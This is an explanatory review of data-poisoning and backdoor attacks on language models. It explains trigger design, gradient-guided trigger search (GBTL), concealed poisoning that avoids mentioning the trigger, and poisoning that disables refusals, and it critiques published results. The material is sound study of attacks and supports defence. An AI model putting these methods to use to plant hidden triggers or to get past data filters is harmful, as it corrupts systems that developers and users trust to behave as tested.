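# Learned data poisoning of large language models, and how it compares with hand-designed attacks

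## How training data can plant hidden behaviour in a language model

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are vulnerable because they learn almost all their behaviour from text that developers gather in bulk and cannot read in full. One kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The behaviour that the attacker wants the trigger to produce is called the payload. A payload can be a wrong label, gibberish, or compliance with a dangerous request that the model would otherwise refuse.

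Backdoors came to text from image recognition. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces them to a 2017 experiment that added digital stickers to training pictures of stop signs. The trained network then misread signs that carried the sticker. In the text attacks that followed, some attackers chose the trigger, which plays the role of the sticker, by hand, and others used an algorithm to find it. Researchers disagree about how much the algorithm improves the attack.

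### How a model learns from text

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Training adjusts these numbers, and words used in similar ways, such as "great" and "amazing", tend to end up with similar embeddings. The rest of the model combines the embeddings through many layers of arithmetic to predict the next token or a label for the whole text.

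The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is −log P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y, the training example's recorded answer for input x. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives 0.01.

For each adjustable number in the model, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure works the same way whether the recorded answer is genuine or planted by an attacker. An attacker who can compute gradients can also keep the model fixed and work out which change to the input would make a chosen output more likely.

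### Where poisoned examples can enter

Developers first train a language model on massive and diverse data, then adapt it by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*).

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Carlini and others showing that an attacker could cheaply take over expired image links in web-scale datasets, and that short-lived edits to Wikipedia could end up in training text.

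Supervised fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of inputs, each paired with the answer the developer wants. It is usually called instruction tuning when the inputs are instructions of many kinds. Organisations often buy or crowdsource these pairs, so a contributor could conceivably be dishonest. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of the web route. In one experiment that Zhao and colleagues review, Wan and others planted a trigger with as few as 100 poisoned instruction examples.

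In preference tuning, people compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. An attacker can poison this stage by supplying dishonest comparisons. Rando and Tramèr used such data to plant a trigger that switches off a model's refusals for any request. Later fine-tuning and preference tuning may undo behaviour planted in pretraining, but this risk is smaller for an attacker who poisons the last stage of training.

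### One backdoor from start to finish

Suppose a company wants a model that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". It fine-tunes a pretrained model on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2), a public dataset used in many backdoor papers. The usual two-label version has 6,920 training reviews of about 19 words each. An attacker has altered some of the negative reviews by adding the meaningless word "cf" at the end and changing their label to "positive".

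When one of these reviews comes up in fine-tuning, the model gives "positive" a low probability, so the loss is large and the gradient produces a large update to the model's weights. The update could make the model treat "tedious" as praise, but many honest reviews with words of that kind are labelled "negative", and training on them counteracts the change. Nothing counteracts a link between "cf" and "positive", because no honest review contains "cf". After enough steps, this link outweighs the rest of the review. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the general principle that a backdoor ties the attacker's output to a feature of the text that is irrelevant to the task.

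The notation of Hou, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger*, makes the same point compactly. If a share α of the training set is poisoned, the average loss is

L(θ) = (1 − α) · L_clean(θ) + α · L_poison(θ),

where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers. The two terms barely compete. A model can lower the poisoned part by learning one extra association and leave the clean part almost as it was.

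Once the company deploys the model, the attacker can make it label any negative review "positive" by adding "cf". *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) gives an example from its own backdoored model. Adding the trigger to a review that calls an action film a train wreck raised the model's confidence in "positive" from 0.11% to 100%.

Researchers measure the outcome by clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output, counting only inputs whose true label differs from the one the attacker wants. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports both for rare words inserted at random places in SST-2 reviews. With BERT, an early language model of 110 million parameters, the ASR was 100%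 and clean accuracy was 90.88%, against 92.20% for a model trained on unpoisoned data.

Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because developers usually check accuracy on held-out reviews, none of which contains the trigger. In *Hidden Killer*, the poisoned model misclassified only about 24 more of the 1,821 test reviews than a clean model did, and a company that has only the poisoned model can't make that comparison. The gap was small partly because the experimenters tuned the amount of poison to keep the loss of clean accuracy under two points. Guessing at triggers doesn't help much either. When Souly and colleagues tried strings similar to the real trigger, their backdoored models mostly behaved normally.

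A high attack success rate (ASR) can still be misleading. Kurita and colleagues inserted their trigger words into negative reviews and gave them to a model with no backdoor, which classified 4.2% of them as positive. That error rate is small, but it can rise when the trigger rewrites the whole sentence. Hou and colleagues show a paraphrasing program turning "over and over again" into "when you get back, it's over". A model without a backdoor might also mislabel a sentence this garbled. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) raises this problem with the field's results in general, and attributes part of the measured success of stealthy attacks to odd or mislabelled inputs. An ASR is therefore most informative when reported with a clean model's error rate on the same triggered inputs.

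Researchers have to define success differently for models that write free text. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues count how often the model switches from English to German after the trigger.

### How much poison, and with what labels

The poison budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker controls, and it varies widely between papers. The *Hidden Killer* result above used 20% of the training set, nearly 1,400 reviews, which is more than an outside contributor could realistically control in most datasets. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), a paper on defences, poisons 10% of the examples outside the target class. At the low end, *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) tested several attacks on SST-2 with a budget of 0.3%.

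Comparing attack success rates across such budgets is close to meaningless. An attack that uses writing style as its trigger exceeded 90% in almost all of its inventors' tests but reached only 27% in the 0.3% test. The models and training set-ups may also differ, so the budget may not explain the whole gap.

In the running example, the poisoned reviews carry a false label, which a person can spot by reading one. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example has a correct label. The attacker would add "cf" only to reviews that really do praise the film, so a checker would find an odd word but no labelling error. The attack is also weaker, probably because the model can already predict "positive" from the praise, so the loss is small and the gradient does little to strengthen the link between "cf" and the label. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* allowed clean-label attacks to poison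 3% of the data, ten times the share it allowed for attacks with false labels.

In *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use the term "clean-label" more loosely. They apply it to their scenario because the inserted text is grammatical and fits its context, which describes the wording rather than the label.

### Triggers chosen by hand

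A hand-designed trigger is one that a person picks without optimisation. The simplest is a rare word. According to Kurita and colleagues, a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor on unrelated inputs and reveal it, and later fine-tuning would overwrite what the model had learned about the word.

A fixed sentence works the same way as rare words but reads as English. In an early attack on text models, Dai and others inserted "I watched this 3D movie" into film reviews. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 100% on BERT and SST-2 for both a fixed sentence and rare words. Both methods share a weakness, which is that the same string appears repeatedly where it does not belong.

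*Hidden Killer* proposes sentence structure as the trigger. A paraphrasing network rewrites each chosen review so that it opens with a subordinate clause ("when you see…"), a pattern uncommon in the training set. Although no particular word recurs, the attack success rate was still 98.18%. Writing style is an even more diffuse trigger. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi and colleagues used a program to rewrite reviews in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, tweets, romantic poetry or song lyrics. Fendley and colleagues call inserted words and sentences "concrete" triggers, because a fixed edit produces them, and call structure and style "meta" triggers, because the text only has to satisfy some general property.

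Recent research still uses these types. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) sorts text triggers in much the same way, and the three test attacks in the 2026 paper on backdoor removal use a rare word, a fixed phrase and a sentence structure as triggers.

The line between hand-designed and learned triggers is a little blurred. In the structure and style attacks, a trained network rewrites the text, but a person chooses the target structure or style. The style attack partly automates that choice. It trains the victim model, the model under attack, to tell rewritten reviews from originals, then uses the style that the model distinguishes best. This is a scored search, although it covers only five styles that people listed beforehand.

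### What an attacker can learn instead

Optimisation can go into the trigger, into the poisoned examples, or into a program that writes triggers.

To learn the trigger, the attacker searches for tokens that push a model towards the payload even before any poisoning, as Qiang and colleagues do in gradient-guided backdoor trigger learning (GBTL). *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* (2025) argues that such a trigger should work better once poisoned training reinforces its effect.

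An attacker can learn poisoned examples by adjusting the text or labels of the training data. Zhao and colleagues describe a family of such attacks as bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The inner problem is ordinary training on the poisoned data. The outer problem is to change the poison so that the trained model misbehaves as much as possible. This takes a lot of computation, because measuring the effect of a change exactly would require training the model again.

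Instead of reusing a single trigger, an attacker can use a language model to generate a different one for each poisoned example. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), the attacker's model continues each input with a sentence that fits the context, and that sentence is the trigger. The victim model has to learn what these sentences have in common, and afterwards any new sentence from the attacker's model can activate the backdoor.

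### Two kinds of attacker

Some attackers can only contribute examples to a dataset, and do not control how somebody else trains a model on it. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who can freely rewrite a fixed number of examples but change nothing else.

Some attackers train a model themselves and publish it for people to download. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning and keep the name data poisoning for attacks that touch only the data. Attackers who publish a model can also change its weights and training loss directly, which someone who only contributes data cannot. Kurita and colleagues replaced the embeddings of their trigger words with the average embedding of ten words typical of the target class. They also added a loss term that penalises the poisoned training when its gradient points against the gradient of the victim's later fine-tuning. When the attacker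 had only IMDb film reviews to poison and the victim then fine-tuned on SST-2, adding this term raised the attack success rate from 14.5% to 99.8%. With Yelp or Amazon reviews, though, poisoned training without the term already reached 100%.

Papers do not always distinguish an attacker who only contributes data from one who also controls training. The style attack in *Mind the Style of Text!* poisons data, but it also adds a second loss to the victim's training, which someone who only contributes data could not do. The attacker in Qiang and colleagues' work falls between the two. He adds about 40 examples, 1% of the training set, and has no control over the training algorithm, but he can query the victim model for its loss and gradients while he searches for the trigger. Without that access, he would have to learn the trigger on a surrogate model that he can inspect and hopes is similar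 to the victim.

### The disagreement

Qiang and colleagues argue that finding triggers by trial and error is slow and cannot ensure success, so a serious attacker will use gradients to find them. The opposing view is that hand-designed triggers already work with a number of poisoned documents that a real attacker could manage. Souly and colleagues, for example, backdoored models of up to 13 billion parameters with 250 documents. On this view, optimisation requires more access and adds little.

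## The case for finding a trigger with gradients

Qiang and colleagues object that attackers relied on slow trial and error, either searching large collections of text for a suitable phrase or asking a capable language model for help. They also object that some attackers never set a precise output as the goal, and that others planted false instructions or labels, which a filter can catch. Qiang and colleagues propose to write the goal as a loss and use the gradient to find a word that lowers it.

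They write that the attack closest to their own work is the one by Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023). *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* uses trigger phrases such as "Joe Biden", and the poisoned model does badly at classifying, summarising or translating any text that mentions him. The complaint about slow searching doesn't quite fit this case, because an attacker who wants to spoil a model's answers about a politician has little choice of trigger. It has to be something that ordinary users will type. Gradient search suits an attacker who will add the trigger himself and does not care which word it is.

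The claim that gradients are faster is hard to assess. Qiang and colleagues cite their main table of results as evidence that their method is "more efficient and effective", but the table contains accuracies and no running times. They also left out the attack by Wan and colleagues because that attack depends on particular phrases. The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether a learned trigger works better than a few simple alternatives, but almost no evidence about how long it takes to find one.

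### Where the method comes from

Someone attacking an image classifier can change every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates. This does not work for text, because a slightly changed embedding almost never matches the embedding of a real token. The attacker has to replace one token with another instead, and trying every possible replacement means running the model once for each.

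HotFlip, a method that Ebrahimi and others published in 2017, made the choice with much less computation. It was designed to fool a trained text classifier by swapping a few characters. A single gradient calculation estimates how every possible swap would change the loss, which avoids having to try each one.

In 2020 Shin and others used the same kind of estimate in AutoPrompt, which looks for a set of tokens that works on every input of a task. They wanted to know what language models had learned in pretraining, so they searched for prompts that would draw out the right answers. Because the estimates are rough, AutoPrompt uses them only to pick candidates, then runs the model to find the best one.

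Zou and others applied the technique to chatbots in 2023. Their greedy coordinate gradient search builds a string of tokens that makes a model more likely to comply when a user appends it to a dangerous request. In each round, the search estimates the effect of many single-token swaps, runs the model on a random sample of the promising ones, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss.

None of these methods changes the model. GBTL is essentially the search of Zou and others, reduced to a token at the end of the input and followed by training on poisoned data that turns the token into a trigger. Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that they build on this search but still call their algorithm novel, though mostly its use is new.

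### What the search minimises

Each input consists of an instruction I, such as a request to label a sentence as positive or negative, and a query x, such as the film review itself. The attacker appends a trigger token δ to the query and wants the model M to give a target answer y_T. GBTL looks for the token with the lowest total loss over a batch of queries:

δ* = arg min over δ in Δ of Σᵢ L(M(I; xᵢ + δ), y_T)

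Here xᵢ + δ is the query with the token added at the end, L is the loss from the previous section computed for the target answer instead of the true one, and Δ is the set of permitted tokens, for example the whole vocabulary. The loss is summed over a batch because the attacker needs a single trigger that works on all the reviews, and a token that works on one may fail on the next.

M in this formula is the model before poisoning, and the formula does not include the training that follows. GBTL relies on the assumption that the word with the lowest loss before training will also be the best trigger after it. This is plausible, since training would then have to change the model less, but the running example with "cf" suggests otherwise. That trigger worked because no honest review contained it, and the loss that GBTL minimises does not measure whether a word appears in honest reviews.

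The formula doesn't enforce good grammar either. Drawing δ from the vocabulary only guarantees that the trigger is a token the model knows, although Qiang and colleagues write that it keeps the trigger meaningful and grammatical. One of the triggers they found is "options". A film review that ends with a stray "options" is no more grammatical than one that ends with "cf", though the word is less strange.

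### One round of the search

The search starts with an arbitrary token and repeats the same steps for a fixed number of rounds.

1. Append the current token to every query in the batch, compute the loss for the target answer, and compute the gradient of the total loss with respect to the token's embedding.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, estimate how the loss would change if that token took the current one's place. The estimate is (e_new − e_current) · g, where the e's are the two embeddings and g is the gradient.
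3. Keep the k tokens whose estimates promise the largest falls in the loss.
4. Draw b of these k tokens at random.
5. Run the model on the whole batch with each of the b tokens in turn (a forward pass, in the usual term), and make the token with the lowest real loss the new current token.

A made-up example with two-number embeddings shows why the last step is necessary. Suppose the current token's embedding is (0, 0) and the gradient is (−2, 1), so increasing the first number lowers the loss by 2 per unit and increasing the second raises it by 1 per unit. The estimated change in loss is 1 × (−2) + 0 × 1 = −2 for a candidate at (1, 0), −2 − 1 = −3 for one at (1, −1), and 2 + 1 = +3 for one at (−1, 1). With k = 2, the shortlist contains (1, −1) and (1, 0), and (1, −1) would be chosen on the estimates alone.

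The estimate treats the loss as linear, which is accurate only close to the current embedding. Suppose the real change in loss at a point (u, v) is −2u + v + 0.5u² + 2v². The gradient gives the first two terms but not the squared terms, which come from the curvature of the loss.

| Candidate | Estimated change in loss | Real change in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | −2 | −1.5 |
| (1, −1) | −3 | −0.5 |
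| (−1, 1) | +3 | +5.5 |

The forward passes reverse the order of the first two candidates, so the search correctly moves to (1, 0). The gradient is still useful because it rules out (−1, 1) without running the model on it, and in a real vocabulary it rules out nearly every candidate this way.

The random draw in step 4 saves computation. Qiang and colleagues add that looking at a different subset in each round helps the search escape local minima, which are tokens that look best only because the search hasn't reached anything better. But the draw can also leave out a good candidate. The algorithm in Qiang and colleagues' first version takes the best token of the subset even if the current token was better, so a round can make the trigger worse. Like trial and error, the search isn't guaranteed to succeed, but it has a stated goal and needs little computation to decide where to look.

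They justify the shortlist by saying that evaluating every token is infeasible. This may be an overstatement for a one-token trigger. LLaMA2, one of the models they attacked, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so trying each one on 32 short reviews would take about a million forward passes. That is wasteful, but probably manageable on one good graphics card. Trying every two-token trigger would be much less practical, because there are about a billion possible pairs.

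### The experiment

Qiang and colleagues attacked four models from two families. LLaMA2, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, is a decoder-only model, which processes input and output as a single stream of text. Flan-T5, at 3 and 11 billion, is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part processes the input and another generates the answer. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 4,000 randomly chosen examples, 40 of them poisoned, and tested it on 500. Training went through the data twice in batches of 32, so the trigger appeared only 80 times in about 250 updates.

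Two of the tasks were labelling the sentiment of film-review sentences, from SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes (RT), with "positive" as the target. In the third, from the Massive dataset, the model sorts requests to a voice assistant into 18 domains, and the attacker wants it to answer "email" every time. The fourth was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

They compared GBTL with four attacks that do not optimise the trigger against the victim. One rewrites text in the style of the Bible, one imposes a fixed sentence structure, and one appends "cf". For the fourth, which they call Oracle-LLM, they asked ChatGPT for a word that would consistently make sentiment models answer "positive" when placed at the end of a sentence. One such word was "notably". They credit the idea to *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, by Shu, Wang and colleagues. However, Shu and colleagues used a language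 model to write whole poisoned examples, such as ones that mention a particular product or name, whereas Oracle-LLM uses one only to choose a trigger. A poor result for Oracle-LLM is therefore weak evidence about Shu and colleagues' attack.

The text also lists a fixed inserted sentence among the rival attacks, but the results table has no row for it. The omission is unfortunate because a fixed sentence had done as well as rare words on BERT.

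The figures below come from the paper's October 2024 version unless a sentence names the first version, from February 2024. In the May 2025 revision, retitled *Learning to Poison Large Language Models for Downstream Manipulation*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2024) still claim a high success rate across sentiment, domain and question-answering tasks.

### What the performance drop rate measures

For the three classification tasks, Qiang and colleagues report a performance drop rate (PDR) instead of an attack success rate:

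PDR = 1 − Acc_poisoned / Acc_benign

Acc_poisoned is the poisoned model's accuracy on inputs with the trigger, and Acc_benign is the accuracy of a model trained on clean data. On the sentiment tasks, each is the average of the model's accuracies on positive and negative reviews.

In the GBTL test on LLaMA2-7b and SST-2, the clean model classified 99.2% of positive and 96.5% of negative reviews correctly, an average of 97.85%. On reviews with the trigger, the poisoned model classified 100% of positive and 16.1% of negative reviews correctly, an average of 58.05%. The PDR is 1 − 58.05/97.85, or 40.7%.

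That result is stronger than it may look, because the PDR cannot reach 100% here. A perfect attack makes the model answer "positive" to everything, so the model is right about every positive review and wrong about every negative one. Its average accuracy is then 50%, and the PDR is 1 − 50/97.85, or 48.9%. For the other three models, the maximum PDR on SST-2 is between 48.3% and 48.7%.

GBTL's PDR on Flan-T5-11b was 54.6%, which is above the ceiling because the model made mistakes that the attacker did not want. The trigger was meant to make the model answer "positive", but with it attached, the model got only 80.6% of positive reviews right, against 98.0% for the clean model. If accuracy on those reviews had stayed at 98.0%, the PDR would have been 45.6%. The same thing happened on RT, where the PDR was 50.9% and the ceiling was 46.5%.

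The PDR can even fall when the attack improves. In a later experiment on defences, Qiang and colleagues poisoned 60 examples instead of 40. Flan-T5-11b then recognised 2.1% of negative reviews with the trigger, down from 7.5%, and its accuracy on positive reviews rose to 88.3%. An attacker would want both changes, but the PDR fell from 54.6% to 53.4%.

A more informative measure is the share of negative reviews containing the trigger that the model still recognises as negative. This is roughly one minus the ASR, but the two can differ because the model could also answer something other than "positive". For Massive, the published figures give only overall accuracy, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers of "email" from wrong answers naming some other domain.

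### Where GBTL wins and where it loses

The table gives the PDR, in per cent, for each attack with 40 poisoned examples.

| Model | Task | Bible style | Sentence structure | "cf" | Oracle-LLM | GBTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7b | SST-2 | 5.0 | 16.1 | 47.3 | 19.9 | 40.7 |
| LLaMA2-7b | RT | 7.9 | 18.2 | 44.8 | 15.1 | 34.8 |
| LLaMA2-7b | Massive | 7.4 | 52.3 | 57.9 | 85.6 | 82.1 |
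| LLaMA2-13b | SST-2 | 5.1 | 14.9 | 39.8 | 38.4 | 47.2 |
| LLaMA2-13b | RT | 10.0 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 26.9 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2-13b | Massive | 10.5 | 35.9 | 55.7 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
| Flan-T5-3b | SST-2 | 6.0 | 15.7 | −1.2 | 0.1 | 47.6 |
| Flan-T5-3b | RT | 8.8 | 16.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 46.1 |
| Flan-T5-3b | Massive | 9.5 | 17.4 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 65.7 |
| Flan-T5-11b | SST-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 54.6 |
| Flan-T5-11b | RT | 10.2 | 20.0 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 50.9 |
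| Flan-T5-11b | Massive | 7.2 | 26.0 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 76.0 |

The Flan-T5 results are the best evidence for learning a trigger. Forty poisoned examples with "cf" had almost no effect on these models. Flan-T5-3b still recognised 97.6% of negative SST-2 reviews that ended in "cf". When the forty examples used GBTL's trigger instead, it recognised only 8.0% of negative reviews that ended in that trigger.

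On LLaMA2-7b the order is reversed, and "cf", which takes no gradients to find, was the stronger attack on both SST-2 and RT. The model recognised 3.1% of negative SST-2 reviews with "cf" and 16.1% with the learned trigger. On RT the figures were 3.6% and 23.4%. Qiang and colleagues write that their attack has the highest PDRs, without making an exception for this model. The first version of the paper compared GBTL only with Oracle-LLM, and GBTL beat it on both sentiment tasks with every model. The results that conflict with the claim appeared when they added "cf" to the comparison.

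GBTL's PDRs on Massive are large, but on both LLaMA2 models the word from ChatGPT did slightly better than the learned one. The difference on the 13b model is only 4 requests out of 500, which is negligible, but even a tie weakens the case for gradients, since asking ChatGPT takes no access to the victim. The learned triggers in the first version of Qiang and colleagues' paper may explain the tie. For the target "email", the search produced "confidentiality" for LLaMA2 and "messages" for Flan-T5. They say the triggers have no strong correlation with the intended answers, which is hard to accept for either word. A person asked to guess a word that suggests email might well say "messages".

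Small gaps in the table are not very reliable. Oracle-LLM reduced LLaMA2-7b's accuracy on Massive to 23.5% in the first version of the paper and 13.2% in the second, although the clean model's accuracy hardly changed. This moved Oracle-LLM from behind GBTL to ahead of it. The large gaps on Flan-T5 appear in both versions.

The two rewriting attacks did poorly on the sentiment tasks, but the experiment may understate how well they can work. *Hidden Killer* used a poisoning rate twenty times as high for the sentence-structure trigger. The rewriting also damaged the text. One published sample turns a scathing remark about a film's footage into a sentence containing a non-existent word. On LLaMA2-7b, the sentence-structure attack lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 99.2% to 86.6%. A working backdoor would have pushed those answers towards "positive", whereas a drop is what one would expect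 if the reviews had become hard to understand.

### Why the learned word might work on Flan-T5

In the first version, Qiang and colleagues suggest that encoder-decoder models resist simple poisoning because of the way they encode inputs and decode outputs. They did not test this, and the two model families differ in other ways. Flan-T5 had already been instruction-tuned on many tasks, which may have fixed its answers too firmly for 80 exposures to "cf" to change them. A word that already made the target output more likely may have needed less training to work as a trigger. The search is supposed to find such words, but the result could also be due to a peculiarity of "cf" in Flan-T5's vocabulary. Trying several random words would have helped to separate these explanations.

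A clean model's error rate on the triggered reviews would also have helped, but the tables don't include it. GBTL selects a word because it pushes an unpoisoned model towards the wrong answer, so part of its PDR could be there before any poisoning, whereas "cf" was not chosen for that property. An appended word like "options" probably flips few reviews by itself, but we can't confirm this without the clean model's error rate.

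For Flan-T5 on SST-2, the search found the trigger "but", one of the most common words in film reviews. Kurita and colleagues had warned that a common word would set off the backdoor on ordinary inputs, and there is some sign of this in the results. Without any added trigger, the poisoned Flan-T5-3b classified 88.9% of negative reviews correctly, against 94.5% for the clean model. That 5.6-point loss is the largest in the table of clean accuracies, and there was no loss when the trigger was "cf". Some of the negative reviews may already have contained "but". Qiang and colleagues describe the poisoned models as behaving completely normally on clean inputs, which is a fair description of the LLaMA2 models but not quite of this one.

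### Mathematics problems

A trigger that produces a one-word label may not be able to control a longer answer. To test this, Qiang and colleagues poisoned the two LLaMA2 models on GSM8K, where the model has to write out several steps of reasoning before it gives a number. For this test, they report ASR instead of PDR.

The Bible-style and Oracle-LLM attacks failed on this task, and the sentence-structure attack did slightly better. GBTL had a much higher ASR than all three. The discussion of these results omits the trigger "cf", which had beaten GBTL on two of the three classification tasks with LLaMA2-7b, so it is unclear whether a learned trigger was necessary.

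In a published sample, the trigger is the word "contradiction" and the problem asks how many packs of bread someone needs for a picnic. The working is correct up to the last line and arrives at four packs, but then the trigger word appears in the answer, followed by a final result of 0. If this is typical, the attack leaves the model's reasoning intact and adds a fixed ending, which is not much harder than producing a fixed label.

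The definition of success matters more here than in the sentiment tasks because, even after clean training, the 7b model solved only 28.33% of the problems and the 13b model 34.42%. Qiang and colleagues write that an attack succeeds when the model gives a malicious response instead of the correct answer. If any wrong answer counted as malicious, a clean model would already score around 70%. Their formula counts only outputs that match the target, which avoids this problem.

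### Using the same trigger on other data and models

The search needs the victim's loss and gradients, which an outsider often lacks. Qiang and colleagues therefore report two kinds of transfer. They reused a trigger learned on SST-2 unchanged on RT, and reused triggers learned on LLaMA2-7b unchanged on LLaMA2-13b.

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks because SST-2 takes its sentences from the film-review collection that makes up RT. The two datasets overlap heavily, so a trigger that works on one should work on the other. Transfer to product reviews or news would have been stronger evidence.

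Transferring the trigger from the 7b to the 13b model is more interesting, because it suggests that a small open model could serve as the surrogate for a larger one. With the trigger found on the 7b model, LLaMA2-13b recognised only 2.9% of negative SST-2 reviews as negative.

This is much better than the 16.1% on the model the search used to choose the word. If success depended on a close fit between the trigger and the victim's gradients, the trigger should do best on that model. "cf" moved in the opposite direction, from 3.1% on the 7b model to 17.3% on the 13b model. The two attacks almost exactly swapped results, but the table doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so we can't tell whether this is chance. It is hard to attribute GBTL's win on the 13b model to precise optimisation, because the search never used that model.

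Qiang and colleagues claim transfer only within a family of models. For each target, their search found different words for LLaMA2 and Flan-T5, and they report no test of one family's trigger on the other. For an attacker without access, this is the most important gap, because a learned trigger made a difference only on the Flan-T5 models.

### Whether the labels stay unchanged

Qiang and colleagues say they insert the trigger while "keeping the instruction and label unchanged", and give this as a reason filters struggle to find the poison. The rest of the paper makes it hard to believe that they leave both unchanged in every task.

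Their published samples suggest the opposite. With the trigger attached, the answer for a negative review is "positive", the domain for a question about film awards changes from general question answering to "email", and the answer to the bread problem changes from 4 to 0. It is unclear from the captions whether these are training examples or outputs of the poisoned model. If they are outputs, they show only that the attack worked, not what the training labels were.

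The way the attack has to work is better evidence of whether the labels were changed. According to the results table, every attack poisons 40 randomly chosen examples. If the labels stayed as they were, roughly half of the poisoned SST-2 reviews would pair the trigger with "negative", and training on them would cancel the effect of the other half. On Massive, which has 18 domains, most of the poisoned requests would pair the trigger with something other than "email". An attack this effective therefore cannot combine random choice with unchanged labels. The 40 examples could have been drawn only from the target class, which would make the attack clean-label in the strict sense, but the paper does not describe this.

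That option is not available for GSM8K. Few school mathematics problems have 0 as their correct answer, and no genuine solution contains a stray "contradiction" just before the result. An attacker would almost certainly have to change the answers to teach the model this ending, and anyone who worked through a poisoned problem would then find the error. Such false labels are one of the weaknesses that Qiang and colleagues criticise in Wan and colleagues' attack.

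## Learning the poisoned examples instead of the trigger

GBTL optimises a trigger and then attaches it to randomly chosen examples. An attacker can instead keep an existing trigger and optimise the text of the poisoned examples. This makes sense when the trigger has to be a particular phrase, such as a film title that ordinary users will type, or when the poisoned examples have to be hard to find. Optimising them is worth the effort only if they work better than ordinary sentences containing the trigger, which take almost no work to write.

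### Two nested problems

The victim picks the weights θ that minimise the training loss on the clean data D and the poison P together:

θ*(P) = arg min over θ of L_train(D ∪ P; θ)

The attacker has a loss of his own, L_adv. For a sentiment backdoor, it could be the loss for the answer "positive" on negative reviews that mention the trigger. He wants the poison that makes this loss as low as possible once the victim has finished training:

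P* = arg min over P of L_adv(θ*(P))

Nobody can solve this exactly for a language model. Scoring one candidate P requires training a model, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^70 possible texts of 15 tokens. In principle, the attacker could instead compute a metagradient, the gradient of L_adv with respect to the training data, traced back through every step of training. For a large model, that takes a lot of memory and computation, and the attacker must know the victim's starting weights and the order of the batches. Even then, the metagradient would be only a rough guide to which tokens to swap, like the gradient in GBTL. Practical attacks differ mainly in what they use in place of the full training run.

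### One step of training instead of thousands

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, replaced the training run with a single step of gradient descent:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L_train(D ∪ P; θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The attacker measures his own loss at θ′ and asks how it would change if he changed a token in the poison. For a small step,

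L_adv(θ′) ≈ L_adv(θ) − η ∇L_adv(θ) · ∇L_train(D ∪ P; θ).

The attacker controls only the poison's contribution to the last gradient. The best poison is therefore text whose training gradient points the same way as the gradient of the attacker's loss, L_adv, so that training on the poison also lowers L_adv. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of L_adv is (3, −1) and η is 0.1. A poisoned example with the training gradient (2, 0) lowers L_adv by about 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, while one with (1, 2) lowers it by about 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1.

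To improve an example, the attacker needs to know how its training gradient changes when one of its token embeddings changes. This is the gradient of a gradient, or a second-order gradient. Wallace and colleagues use it to estimate the effect of every possible token swap, much as GBTL does with an ordinary gradient. They then compute L_adv after the simulated step for the 50 most promising tokens at each position and keep the best one.

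A poisoned example tuned to one model and one batch might fail in a real training run. The researchers therefore averaged the gradient over random batches and over several unpoisoned models trained from different random seeds and stopped at different points. They tested the poison on freshly trained models that the search had not used, although these had the same architecture.

### Poison that never mentions the trigger

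A company that notices its model classifies everything about a certain film as positive will probably search the training data for the title. To defeat that search, Wallace and colleagues started with negative sentences that contained the title and were labeled "positive", then replaced tokens until none from the title remained.

The sentiment test used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on a version of SST-2 with 67,439 examples. Fifty concealed examples, less than 0.1% of the data, made the model label 49% of negative sentences containing "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 points. But fifty of the original sentences, with the trigger phrase left in and no optimisation, succeeded 100% of the time for each of the three phrases tested.

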